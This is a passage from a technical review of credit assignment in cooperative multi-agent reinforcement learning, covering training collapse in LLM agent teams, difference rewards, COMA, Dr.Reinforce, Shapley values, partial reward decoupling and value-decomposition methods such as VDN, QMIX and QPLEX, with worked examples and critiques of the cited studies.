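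The formula explains less of the collapse than it may seem to. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient grows without limit if the factor does, but the factor can't exceed N − 1 in a group of N attempts. If one attempt's reward differs from the mean by d, the other differences must add up to −d, so their squares total at least d²/(N − 1). All N squared differences total Nσ², so d² is at most (N − 1)σ². The search team used groups of five, which limits the factor to 4. The factor measures squared length, so the group baseline could at most double the typical length of an update.

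A rise to 80 therefore probably required z itself to grow. Unlikely outputs tend to have larger gradients, so z could have grown if early noisy updates led the search agent to write increasingly improbable text. That would be the kind of feedback loop described earlier, but the experiment doesn't establish that it occurred.

The formula also fails to predict which half of the remedy helped more. With rewards of 0 and 1 in groups of five, using each agent's own mean keeps the factor at or below 1.56. Using only each agent's own standard deviation leaves the gap between the means in place, yet that version scored higher. Feng and colleagues suggest that the agents' advantages differed more in spread than in average.

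They attribute the team's avoidance of search to the large gradients, which is a plausible inference. But the verifier may have started avoiding search first, leaving the search agent to learn from a few unusual calls. Plotting the number of calls alongside the gradient length would show which change came first. Large gradients also don't always lead to collapse. The separate 3B search models had frequent gradient spikes under GRPO too, yet finished only 2.4 points behind Dr. MAS.

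Search agents can collapse without any teammates. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which a model's output turned into garbled text and then repetition. It suggests that failed attempts kept pushing the model away from well-formed language, and there were too few successes to pull it back. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, however, neither the single 7B agent nor the team with shared weights scored that low, so separate weights probably contributed to the low score.

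*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* says *Dr. MAS* establishes that unmodified GRPO is unstable with several agents. "Can be unstable" would be more accurate, because seven of the eight GRPO teams finished within 5 points of their Dr. MAS versions.

### Declines that per-agent normalisation doesn't prevent

Zeng and colleagues used the same kind of per-agent normalisation in all 36 training runs, and five runs still declined on maths. In all five, each role had its own weights. In four of them, three voters or workers did the same job and shared one set of weights. Those agents' outputs became more random after the peak, and their accuracy fell.

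The cause seems to have been how often the software updated those weights. Each voter or worker supplied a full batch of data, so the weights they shared received three optimizer steps for every one that another role's weights received. When Zeng and colleagues merged the three steps into one for one voting team, the team learned just as fast and did not decline, even over a longer test period. A version that rewarded each voter for its own answer still declined, so better credit assignment alone would not have solved the problem.

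When all the roles shared one set of weights, the agents that wrote solutions learned slowly instead. Training averaged each output's loss over its length, which gave the deciding agent's short verdicts a large share of the gradient. When the roles in one voting team were reweighted by length, the team learned almost as fast as the version with separate weights, but then it also declined. Zeng and colleagues ran each setting once, so these comparisons are better evidence of possible causes than of how often declines occur.

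Per-agent normalisation also gives every word in an output the same advantage. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a signal for individual words, based on what teammates wrote later. This raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 8.9 points over Dr. MAS with GRPO. An additional language model selected which facts to extract from the messages, so its own knowledge may account for some of the gain.

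### Teams that change during an episode

Value estimates can also go wrong because the team or its task changes partway through an episode. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, studied this with three simulated firefighters on a 3×3 grid. Each firefighter stays in place and can either fight a fire or do nothing. The grid starts with two medium fires, and the team gets a penalty of −1 when a fire burns out.

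Saleh Abadi and Soh compared a fixed version of the task with four that changed. In one, agents temporarily dropped out to refill or repair their equipment. In another, new fires started and existing ones changed in strength. In a third, wear and repairs changed the agents' range, capacity and firefighting power. The fourth combined all three.

They trained policies with two methods, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) and MAPPO (a multi-agent version of PPO with a central critic), for 160,000 episodes and tested each policy in 250 runs. Both methods earned the most reward in the fixed version and the least when all the changes occurred together. Changes in ability alone reduced the reward less than absent agents or changing fires did.

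The training curves were also less stable. DQN's prediction error stayed high for longer and fluctuated, and Saleh Abadi and Soh report frequent oscillations in its value estimates. MAPPO's policy and critic losses became noisier too. Training took about 1.2 times as long to converge when the team or task could change.

Saleh Abadi and Soh conclude that the changes caused agents to assign credit wrongly. Their results are consistent with this, but the changes may also have made the task harder. A team with an absent member will put out fewer fires even if every agent knows exactly what its actions are worth, and new fires create more chances of a penalty. Prediction errors also grow when outcomes are harder to predict, even if the estimates are right on average. Comparing each team with the best possible policy for the same version of the task would separate poor learning from a harder task.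 The 250 test runs used one fixed random seed, and they don't show how much the results would vary if the agents were trained again.

These changes also differ from those that a learning teammate causes. Fires and equipment followed the same rules throughout training, so an agent with enough information could learn what to expect from them, whereas the rules themselves change when a teammate learns.

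The networks needed inputs of a fixed size, so Saleh Abadi and Soh filled the places of missing agents and fires with placeholder values and blocked unavailable actions. They call this a workaround because it requires a limit on the team size and the number of tasks. A trainer who uses it should check that the critic's input identifies which agents are present and what each can currently do. Plotting the critic's error separately for the steps before and after a change in the agents or tasks would show whether these changes are causing the instability. If the error is just as high before them, the cause is probably elsewhere.

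## Calculating each agent's contribution

Dr. MAS reduces noise without measuring what each agent contributed. Measuring that requires knowing the reward the team would have earned if the agent had acted differently, which nobody observes. That reward can come from a simulator, a formula or a trained network. Each has drawbacks, and some methods also change what the agents learn.

### The difference reward

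Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, paid each agent the team reward minus the reward the team would have had if that agent had taken a default action:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a, with agent i's action replaced by cᵢ)

Here a is the team's joint action and cᵢ is agent i's default action, which is often to do nothing. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so any change in its action that raises Dᵢ raises R by the same amount. If a better action raises the team reward from 7 to 9, and the team would have earned 4 without the agent, the difference reward rises from 3 to 5.

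This guarantee covers only one agent changing its action at a time. In the climbing game, an agent that switches alone to the best action lowers the reward from 7 to −30, and its difference reward falls by the same 37 points, so better credit doesn't help the team move beyond the reward of 7.

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. The reward for a night with x visitors was x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, so six visitors on every night would take only 42 agents. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, so that only one night's reward falls to almost zero.

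Dividing each night's reward equally among its visitors gives agents the wrong incentive. A seventh visitor to a good night lowers the team reward by 0.03 but receives 0.31, so agents leave the crowded night for the good ones and lower the reward there. The difference reward gives that seventh visitor −0.03 and gives an agent on the crowded night about 0, so the agent does better to stay on the crowded night.

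At week 2,000 of a typical run, the team earned 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal shares. The team also reached the best arrangement with the team reward, but this took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. In a version where only one night counted, the team reward took five times as long. Wolpert and colleagues used the same learning settings for all three rewards, so tuning each one separately might have narrowed these gaps.

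In a one-step task like this, the choice of default affects the noise in the update but not its average. In the earlier 0/1 game, the team reward is the sum of the agents' picks, so with a default of 0, an agent's difference reward equals its own pick. Its update is ½ when it picks 1 and 0 when it picks 0, which averages ¼ with a standard deviation of ¼, however large the team is. With a default of ½, the average pick, the noise disappears, as it did with Kuba and colleagues' baseline.

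Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, therefore preferred to compare an agent's action with its own average behaviour, which they called the aristocrat utility. This reward is circular because learning from it changes the agent's average behaviour, which makes the reward out of date. They often used a fixed default close to the average instead, and found that this usually left much less noise than removing the agent altogether.

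Policy-gradient methods avoid the circularity. They can recompute the average from the current policy at every update, because subtracting the average doesn't change the mean update under the condition given earlier for baselines.

### COMA: a critic in place of the simulator

Difference rewards usually require a simulator that the trainer can return to an earlier moment and run again with one action changed. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, wanted to train StarCraft units, and the game doesn't allow this. Their method, COMA, uses a central critic to estimate the return the team would have collected after each alternative action. For each agent, it works as follows:

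1. Give the critic the state of the game and the actions the teammates actually took.
2. Get its estimate of the team's return for every action the agent could have taken.
3. Average these estimates, weighting each by the probability the agent's policy gives that action.
4. Subtract the average from the estimate for the action the agent took. The result is the agent's advantage.

Suppose a unit attacks with probability 0.5, moves with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.2, and the critic's estimates are 12, 8 and 6. The average is 9.6, so the advantages are +2.4 for attacking, −1.6 for moving and −3.6 for waiting. If a teammate's action had added 5 to all three estimates, the advantages would be the same.

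The critic needs only one output for each action of the agent it is scoring. With five agents that have ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs, whereas a network with one output per joint action would need 100,000.

Foerster and colleagues trained teams of three to five units, with 35 runs per method. The units shared a reward equal to the damage they dealt minus half the damage they took, plus bonuses for kills and for winning. The table shows the percentage of battles won. The method in the third column is the closest comparison because it also used a central critic, but it subtracted an ordinary estimate of the team's value.

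| Battle | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Handwritten strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

COMA beat the separate critics by an average of 23.5 points. About 16.5 of those points came from using a central critic and only 7 from the counterfactual baseline. In the battle with mixed units, COMA lost to a simple handwritten rule under which the units advanced and attacked one enemy at a time.

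The method also depends heavily on an accurate critic. Errors in a baseline alone would only add noise, but COMA also takes the chosen action's value from the critic, so the critic's errors can bias the advantage. If the critic in the example wrongly estimated the value of waiting as 14, the average would rise to 11.2 and waiting would get an advantage of +2.8, the highest of the three. Subtracting COMA's baseline from the team's actual return would remove this bias but add noise.

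Later comparisons have been less favourable to COMA. Zarov and colleagues point to studies from 2020 and 2022 in which PPO with shared weights, trained on the team reward alone, matched counterfactual and value-decomposition methods on StarCraft benchmarks. The counterfactual baseline may still be useful, since PPO is a stronger learning algorithm than the one COMA used, but a new credit method has to outperform a well-tuned PPO team.

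### Dr.Reinforce: comparing rewards instead of returns

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) argues that COMA's critic is harder to train than necessary. The critic has to predict all future reward, and its training targets include its own changing estimates for the next step. Predicting the reward for a single step is ordinary regression, because the true reward is observed immediately and the reward function doesn't change.

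Their method, Dr.Reinforce, therefore takes the difference at the level of the reward:

Δr = r − Σ π(b) × R(s, b, teammates' actions), summing over the agent's possible actions b

It adds up these differences from the current step to the end of the episode, discounted as usual, and uses the total in place of the return. A trainer who knows the reward formula can calculate each difference, Δr, exactly. If the formula is unknown, a version called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict the reward for each alternative action.

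The main tests used teams of three, five and eight agents on a 10×10 grid. In one task the agents spread out to cover landmarks, and in the other they stayed close to a randomly moving prey. The 2020 results came from ten runs per method. With three agents, both COMA and Dr.ReinforceR learned to cover the landmarks well. With more agents, both did worse than the exact version, though Dr.ReinforceR did better than COMA.

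The journal version, *Difference rewards policy gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2022), repeated the tests with 30 runs and new settings. This time Dr.ReinforceR generally matched the exact version, while COMA was already well behind with three agents. In the prey task, COMA did worse than agents that simply learned from the team reward. The critic's errors help explain this, since in the landmark task they could be larger than the whole range of the true values. But Castellini and colleagues tuned the learning rates with three agents and reused them for larger teams. COMA's different results in the two versions also suggest that its performance depends a lot on the settings.

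In StarCraft II, Dr.ReinforceR's returns were almost never lower than those of the other methods over ten runs per map. On some of the harder maps, though, it won few games despite its higher returns.

### Actions that pay off later

In tasks with delayed rewards, Dr.Reinforce can fail to credit an agent for an action that helps the team later. Suppose a robot can press a switch that earns nothing immediately but earns the team 10 at the next step, whatever any agent does then. If the robot presses the switch, its difference at the next step is 10 − 10 = 0. If it doesn't, the difference is 0 − 0 = 0. Because the difference is the same in both cases, the robot gets no signal to press the switch.

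This happens because Δr compares the agent's action at each step with its average action in the same state. At any later step, the agent samples its action from its policy, so Δr averages to zero regardless of which state its earlier choices led to. With exact rewards, only the immediate difference affects the average update, and later differences add only noise.

Castellini and colleagues prove that their baseline is unbiased when every agent sees the full state, and acknowledge that this fails when agents see only part of it. But even their proof for the full-state case has a gap, because it treats later states as if they didn't depend on the agent's current action. The gap may have done little harm in the landmark task, where a step towards a landmark changes the reward at once, but it could matter more in battle. On one StarCraft map, COMA did well and their method did not. Castellini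 and colleagues suggest that their agents learned to take whatever action gave the most reward at each step and never discovered how to win.

A simple repair is to subtract the average only at the current step and leave later rewards unchanged. The robot would then get the full 10 for pressing the switch. This signal is noisier than a good critic's because it is still affected by everything the teammates do later.

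*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) had dealt with delayed effects in another way, by resetting both the agent's action and everything that action later affects. In the switch example, that means comparing the 10 with a world in which the switch is off, so the robot gets full credit. It is hard to know what the action affected, however. In simulated computer networks, Wolpert and Tumer used a crude guess and reset all traffic bound for the same destination.

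Even so, routers that learned from this reward usually did better than routers that each sent their own traffic by the lowest-cost route. The second group's cost per packet was up to 32% higher. But an algorithm with full knowledge of the network made some of the learners' decisions, and without it they did worse than lowest-cost routing in the largest network.

Rerunning the rest of the episode for every action would also capture delayed effects, but with ten robots and 200 steps, this would require 2,000 reruns per episode.

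### The Shapley value

A difference reward measures what an agent adds to a team that is already complete. The Shapley value instead averages what the agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble. Suppose the team earns 1 if agent 1 acts and at least one of agents 2 and 3 also acts, and all three do. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival raises the reward to 1 |
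|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 makes the difference in four orders and the others in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In general, for a team of n agents,

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ], summing over every group C that excludes agent i

where v(C) is what the group C earns while the other agents take their default actions. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before agent i.

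Shapley values always add up to the reward of the full team. Agents that add the same amount to every group get equal values, and an agent that never adds anything gets zero. Difference rewards don't add up this way. If a team of three earns a reward of 1 and every agent is essential, each agent's difference reward is 1, for a total of 3. This doesn't matter for training, because the agents don't have to split a fixed reward.

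Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the team grows, since 20 agents can form more than a million groups. The trainer can instead estimate each agent's contribution by drawing a random order, adding the agents one at a time, recording how much each one changes the reward, and averaging the results over many random orders. With 100 orders, the estimate for agent 1 in the example has a standard error of about 0.05. For a team of ten, 100 orders require about 1,000 evaluations, compared with about ten for difference rewards.

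Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, replaced these evaluations with a network trained to predict an agent's added value directly from the state and the actions of the group it joins. They averaged these predictions over sampled groups. Subtracting separate estimates of the group's value with and without the agent is unstable, because each estimate has its own error. On navigation, hunting and traffic tasks, they report significantly faster learning than with COMA and several other methods.

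Wang and colleagues also argue that the Shapley value guarantees convergence to the highest team reward, because no group of agents gets less than it could earn alone. That property holds in a convex game, where an agent's added value never shrinks as the group grows. It fails in the example, where agents 1 and 2 could earn 1 without agent 3 but their Shapley values total only 5/6. The condition they state is weaker than convexity, requiring only that merging two separate groups never lowers their total reward. The example meets that condition, so the guarantee doesn't hold for teams with redundant members.

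These methods have also proved difficult to train. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes them as notoriously unstable because they must learn the values of many groups. It instead trains agents' values to satisfy the properties that define the Shapley value, without estimating every group's value. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), covered later, also avoids the full calculation. Its method for language models removes one worker at a time, so each worker's credit is really a difference reward.

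### When two agents can replace each other

The same example shows how differently these measures treat redundancy. The COMA row assumes that each agent acts half the time and that the critic is exact. Dr.Reinforce gives the same numbers as COMA because the task lasts one step.

| Signal for agents 1, 2 and 3 | All three act | Agent 3 does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
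| Difference reward | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| COMA | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

When all three act, agents 2 and 3 each get a difference reward of zero, although the team would earn nothing without both of them. Agent 2's signal returns as soon as agent 3 fails to act. If agents 1 and 3 act with probabilities p₁ and p₃, acting earns agent 2 an average difference reward of

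p₁(1 − p₃)

If agent 1 is reliable, this value is 0.5 when agent 3 acts half the time and 0.05 when it acts 95% of the time.

If only the team reward matters, this is not an error. The team's expected reward is p₁ × [1 − (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)], and raising p₂ increases it at a rate of exactly p₁(1 − p₃). When agent 3 is reliable, the signal disappears because agent 2 can't improve the team's reward. Agent 2 is redundant rather than starved. The 132 agents crowded into one night at the bar were also redundant, and their near-zero rewards kept them from crowding the other nights.

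The Shapley value can reinforce the wrong behaviour here. Suppose the team incurs a penalty of 0.1 for each agent that acts. When the other two always act, agent 2's action adds nothing but the penalty, so its difference reward is −0.1. Its Shapley value is 1/6 − 0.1, or about +0.07, so it learns to keep acting. The Shapley value can also give too little credit. When agent 3 does nothing, agent 2's action is worth 1 to the team before the penalty, but agent 2 receives credit for only 1/2. If the penalty for its action were 0.6, agent 2 would learn to stop, and the team would lose 0.4.

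Zero credit does become a problem if the trained team will face failures that never happened in training. Suppose agents 2 and 3 each break down in 10% of real episodes, independently. If both have learned the job, at least one can do it in 99% of episodes. If only agent 3 has learned it, that falls to 90%. The remedy is to include breakdowns in training. Disabling agent 3 in a tenth of the episodes gives agent 2 an average difference reward of at least 0.1 for acting, as long as agent 1 does its part. This rewards agent 2 for being a backup without changing the credit formula.

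Shapley values are still more useful for deciding which agents to keep, as with the duplicated agents in the office team described earlier.

### Partial reward decoupling

Some teams have a separate reward for each agent, although the goal is to maximise the total. An agent may affect only a few of those rewards. Partial reward decoupling drops the others from that agent's update. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) introduced the method and found that it learned faster and more stably than a standard method using the total reward. It also did better than training each agent only on its own reward, which ignores the help agents can give each other.

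If agent i can't influence agent j's future reward, that reward adds only noise to agent i's update, and the noise averages to zero. Suppose ten warehouse robots earn separate rewards that vary independently and equally, and one robot can affect only its own reward and those of two neighbours. Dropping the other seven rewards from that robot's update removes 70% of the variance, so it needs about 30% as many episodes to estimate its effect equally well.

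The method learns which rewards to drop from each agent's update. A critic predicts each agent's future reward, using attention weights that control how much each teammate's action affects the prediction. If the critic gives agent i's action almost no weight in predicting agent j's reward, agent i's update excludes that reward.

Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024) combined this with MAPPO in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their version can reduce a teammate's influence on the update gradually instead of applying a strict cutoff, which they found worked significantly better. It also needs far fewer critic evaluations, because the number grows in proportion to the team size rather than with its square. The original needed up to 100 for each update of a ten-agent team.

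They report faster learning and better final performance than MAPPO, COMA, QMIX and several other methods on a range of tasks, including StarCraft II. The new method mostly avoided the spikes in gradient variance seen with MAPPO, which supports the explanation that it works by removing noise. A version for teams with a single shared reward also beat MAPPO.

Kapoor and colleagues probably understate how much noise a large team can create. They say that their upper limit on the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The variance itself does grow that way when the agents' rewards vary independently. But their limit also allows for rewards that rise and fall together, and with equal variances it grows with the square of the number of agents. Dropping irrelevant rewards could therefore help even more when shared randomness affects all the rewards.

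The main risk is dropping a reward that the agent does affect. A small attention weight shows only that the critic isn't using an agent's action, perhaps because it hasn't yet learned that the action matters. Trainers can check by resampling the agent's action, as described earlier, and seeing whether the dropped rewards change.

Decoupling also doesn't separate agents that affect the same reward. In the redundancy example all three agents do, so there is nothing to drop.

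### Comparing the methods

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that difference rewards and counterfactual baselines scale poorly and need privileged information. The need for privileged information matters less when training takes place in a simulator. How badly a method scales depends on where it gets its counterfactuals. Reruns take more computing time as the team grows, while a critic's predictions may become less accurate.

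| Method | Extra simulation | What the trainer needs | Main source of bias | Remaining noise | Redundant agents when all act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | One rerun per agent and action | Resettable simulator or reward formula | Reruns that stop before delayed effects appear | Luck in the original run and the rerun | Get 0 |
| COMA | None | Critic that scores every action | Errors in the critic | Mostly the agent's own exploration | Get 0 |
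| Dr.Reinforce | None | Reward formula or trained reward network | Ignores delayed effects | Differences from later steps | Get 0 |
| Sampled Shapley value | One run per agent for each sampled order | Simulator or network that can score partial teams | Credits agents for teams that aren't the real one | Sampling error | Share the credit |
| Partial reward decoupling | None | Critic with attention, and usually a reward for each agent | Dropping a reward the agent does affect | Rewards the agent can affect | No change |

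For a short task with a fast simulator, the difference reward is the safest choice because it doesn't rely on a network's estimates. In longer tasks a critic is usually more practical, but the trainer should check some of its estimates for untried actions by rerunning the simulation with those actions. The credit depends on these estimates, and they are likely to be the least accurate because the critic was trained on few examples of actions the agents rarely take.

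## Letting a network learn how to divide the value

Difference rewards and COMA calculate an agent's credit by comparing its action with an alternative. Value decomposition instead trains a network to predict the team's return by combining one value per agent. Each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own part of the network.

### A sum of values

The value decomposition network (VDN) that Sunehag and colleagues introduced adds the agents' values together:

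Q_total = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Q_total is the predicted team return after a joint action, and each Qᵢ depends only on what agent i has seen and done. Agents have no individual rewards, and training is ordinary Q-learning on Q_total. The target is the team reward plus the discounted highest Q_total at the next step, and the error is the target minus the prediction. Because Q_total is the sum of the Qᵢ, the same error passes back to every agent's network.

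The network learns to assign credit only over many steps. Suppose robot A delivers a shelf, earning the team a reward of 1, while robot B turns on the spot. Ignoring later rewards, if the current values are 0.3 for A's action and 0.1 for B's, the prediction is 0.4 and the error is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, both values rise by 0.06, although B did nothing useful. Later, B turns on the spot again while A waits, and the team earns nothing. If waiting has a value of 0, the prediction is now 0.16, so the error is −0.16 and the value of B's action falls. The predictions can match the rewards in both kinds of step only if delivering has a high value and turning has a low one.

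Summing the agents' values also removes noise that teammates cause. In the earlier 0/1 game, the team reward is the sum of the picks, so for an agent that learns alone from that reward, it always varies with its teammates' picks. VDN can value each agent's pick of 1 at 1 and its pick of 0 at 0, which makes the prediction exact for every combination of picks.

After training, each agent can choose its action alone because a sum is largest when each of its terms is largest. Eight agents with ten actions each can find the best joint action by comparing 80 values instead of 100 million combinations. Training uses the same shortcut to compute the target.

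### Seven two-player tasks

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-player maze tasks, with ten random seeds per task and 50,000 episodes per run. Each agent saw only four squares ahead and two to either side. In Fetch, which had three maps, the agents carried items back from the far side, and the team earned 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each return. In Switch, also with three maps, they had to get past each other to reach opposite ends. In Checkers, the team gained 10 points when one agent took an apple and lost 10 when it took a lemon, but gained or lost only 1 when the other agent did. To score well, the second agent had to clear the lemons and leave the apples to its teammate.

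Averaged over the tasks, every version of VDN did better than both agents that learned separately from the team reward and a single network that chose both agents' actions. In Fetch, the learned values largely separated the two agents' work. An agent's value rose just before it returned an item, although both agents received the points.

VDN did not reliably prevent lazy agents, however. On the one-corridor Fetch map, it still produced a lazy agent when the agents had separate networks. Agents that shared a network and received a label identifying their role learned the task perfectly. The role label also helped in Switch, where two identical agents have trouble deciding which should back out of a corridor.

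Shared weights caused trouble in Checkers because one agent's rewards were ten times larger than the other's, and a single network had to predict both. Sharing weights with role labels is therefore a reasonable first choice when agents have similar jobs. When their rewards differ this much, it is worth trying separate networks and then checking each agent for laziness.

### When a sum gives useful credit

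Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the values that one round of fitting a sum produces. Their result assumes that the agents chose their actions independently in the training data, that every combination of actions can occur, and that each agent can identify the situation from what it observes. In the simplest case, where every agent sees the full state,

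Qᵢ(aᵢ) = average target when agent i takes aᵢ − (n − 1)/n × average target overall

An arbitrary constant can also move from one agent's value to another's, but it cancels in the sum and does not affect any agent's choice. In the 0/1 game, the average reward is 1 + (n − 1)/2 when agent i picks 1 and n/2 overall, so agent i's value for picking 1 is exactly 1.

The second term works like a counterfactual baseline. The factor (n − 1)/n is there because the agents' values must add up to the team's. If every joint action earns 1, each agent gets a value of 1/n, whereas COMA gives each agent an advantage of 0.

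Wang and colleagues compare this credit to COMA's, but COMA holds the teammates' actual actions fixed, while VDN averages over everything they did in the data. This makes VDN vulnerable to the trap in the climbing game. If both agents explore at random, the best-fitting sum assigns 8.8 to the pair (c, c), which earns only 5, and −9.2 to the best pair, (a, a), which earns 11. Sunehag and colleagues argue that centralised training eases the coordination problem Claus and Boutilier described, but that training doesn't help here.

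### When training diverges

Fitting a sum can also make the estimated values grow without limit. Suppose two agents each pick 1 or 2. If both pick 1, the episode ends, and otherwise they return to the same state. The team never earns anything, so the state's true value is 0. But if the current estimate is a positive number V, the target is 0 when both pick 1 and γV for the other three combinations, where γ is the discount factor. When the data contain all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum gives its highest value, 1.25γV, to the combination in which both pick 2, and that value becomes the new estimate. With γ = 0.9, the estimate grows by 12.5% each round and about tenfold in 20 rounds.

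Wang and colleagues constructed a two-state example, this time with a reward. The values diverge from any starting point when the data come from uniformly random play and γ is above 0.8, the same threshold as in the simpler case.

Training on data from the agents' current policies helps. Wang and colleagues prove that, when random exploration is low enough, at least one stable set of values leads to the best policy. The simpler case shows why. If each agent picks 2 with probability q, each round multiplies the estimate by γ(1 + (1 − q)²). At q = 0.95 this is 1.0025γ, so the estimate shrinks for any discount factor up to about 0.997. However, the guarantee is local. It applies to a team already close to a good solution and doesn't ensure that a team will find one.

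### QMIX: more than a sum

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, which replaces the sum with a small mixing network. The only requirement is that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore pick its own best action, and the combined choices maximise the team's value.

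QMIX enforces this by giving the mixing network only non-negative weights. A second network sets those weights from the full state of the game, so an agent's value can matter much more in some situations than in others. The trainer can discard both networks after training.

Rashid and colleagues show the benefit in a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between a game that always gives a reward of 7 and one that gives 8 if both agents pick B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN adds the agents' individual values together, and no such sum can match the rewards in the second game. It estimated that game's best outcome at 6.5, so Agent 1 chose the first game and the team received 7. QMIX estimated the best outcome correctly, and the team received 8.

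QMIX still can't represent a game in which an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this example:

| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 | Agent 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks 0 | 12 | −12 | −12 |
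| Agent 1 picks 1 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

In Hu and colleagues' example, agent 1 should choose action 0 if agent 2 does and avoid it otherwise, but QMIX has to rank agent 1's actions the same way in both cases. It ranks action 0 last, and the team gets a reward of 0 instead of 12.

The limit on what QMIX can represent doesn't fully explain this mistake, because QMIX could have learned a better ranking. If it ranked 0 first for both agents, it could fit the 12 exactly and give every other combination −6, for a total squared error of 288. The best fit that ranks 0 last, as QMIX did after training, has an error of 461.

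Hu and colleagues found that changing the penalty from −12 to −0.5 was enough for QMIX to find the best pair. This repair is sensible if the penalty was only meant to guide learning, but not if it represents real harm, such as a collision.

### QPLEX and LICA

Agents can act alone if their individual best actions together form the team's best joint action. QMIX's rule guarantees this condition but also excludes many games that could meet it. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) removed the extra restriction.

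QPLEX splits each agent's value into the value of its best action and a shortfall, which is zero for the best action and negative or zero for any other. It multiplies each shortfall by a positive weight and adds the results to the team's best value. The weights can depend on everyone's actions, but because they are always positive, a shortfall can never raise the total.

This is flexible enough to represent the table above. With the team's best value set to 12 and a shortfall of −1 for each agent that picks 1 or 2, a weight of 24 gives 12 − 24 = −12 if only one agent makes such a pick. If both do, weights of 6 each give 12 − 12 = 0.

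In their theoretical study, Wang and colleagues prove that a method with this flexibility converges to the best values if the data cover every joint action and each agent can identify the situation. They also trained agents using only stored StarCraft data from nine maps, and found that QPLEX did well and VDN did poorly. They added the full state to each agent's observations to match the theory, but they note that earlier work found similar results with agents that saw only part of it.

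Flexibility requires a larger network with more parameters to learn. On one StarCraft map, Hu and colleagues counted about 476,000 parameters in QPLEX's original mixing network and 41,000 in QMIX's.

*Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces LICA, which drops the restriction altogether. Its central critic takes the state and every agent's action probabilities and predicts the team's return. Training then adjusts each policy to raise this prediction. The agents choose actions from their policies instead of searching for the action with the highest value, so their values don't have to rank actions consistently.

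This freedom creates several problems. The policies can settle on poor actions too early, and the usual entropy bonus has little effect on a policy that already puts most of its probability on one action. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the bonus's gradient by the policy's current entropy, which strengthens the effect as entropy falls. LICA also needs fresh data from the current policies. Zhou and colleagues trained for 64 million steps on the harder StarCraft maps and named sample efficiency as a goal for future work. Another problem is that the critic learns from the actions agents took, but the policies learn from its predictions for action probabilities, which were not in its training data. Using probabilities often worked better than sampling actions in their tests, although they don't have a full explanation.

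Zhou and colleagues also argue that LICA handles a case where COMA fails. Two cars meet at a junction, and the team earns 1 if exactly one of them goes. If each car goes with probability one half, COMA's average advantage is zero. But the true gradient is also zero, because neither car can improve the expected reward by changing its own probability while the other's stays at one half. Any method with an exact critic would have the same problem at that point, so it isn't specific to counterfactual credit.

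### PPO with the plain team reward

A trainer may not need any of these methods. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested MAPPO, a multi-agent PPO method that learns from the team reward without trying to divide it. They searched over the same number of settings for MAPPO and QMIX.

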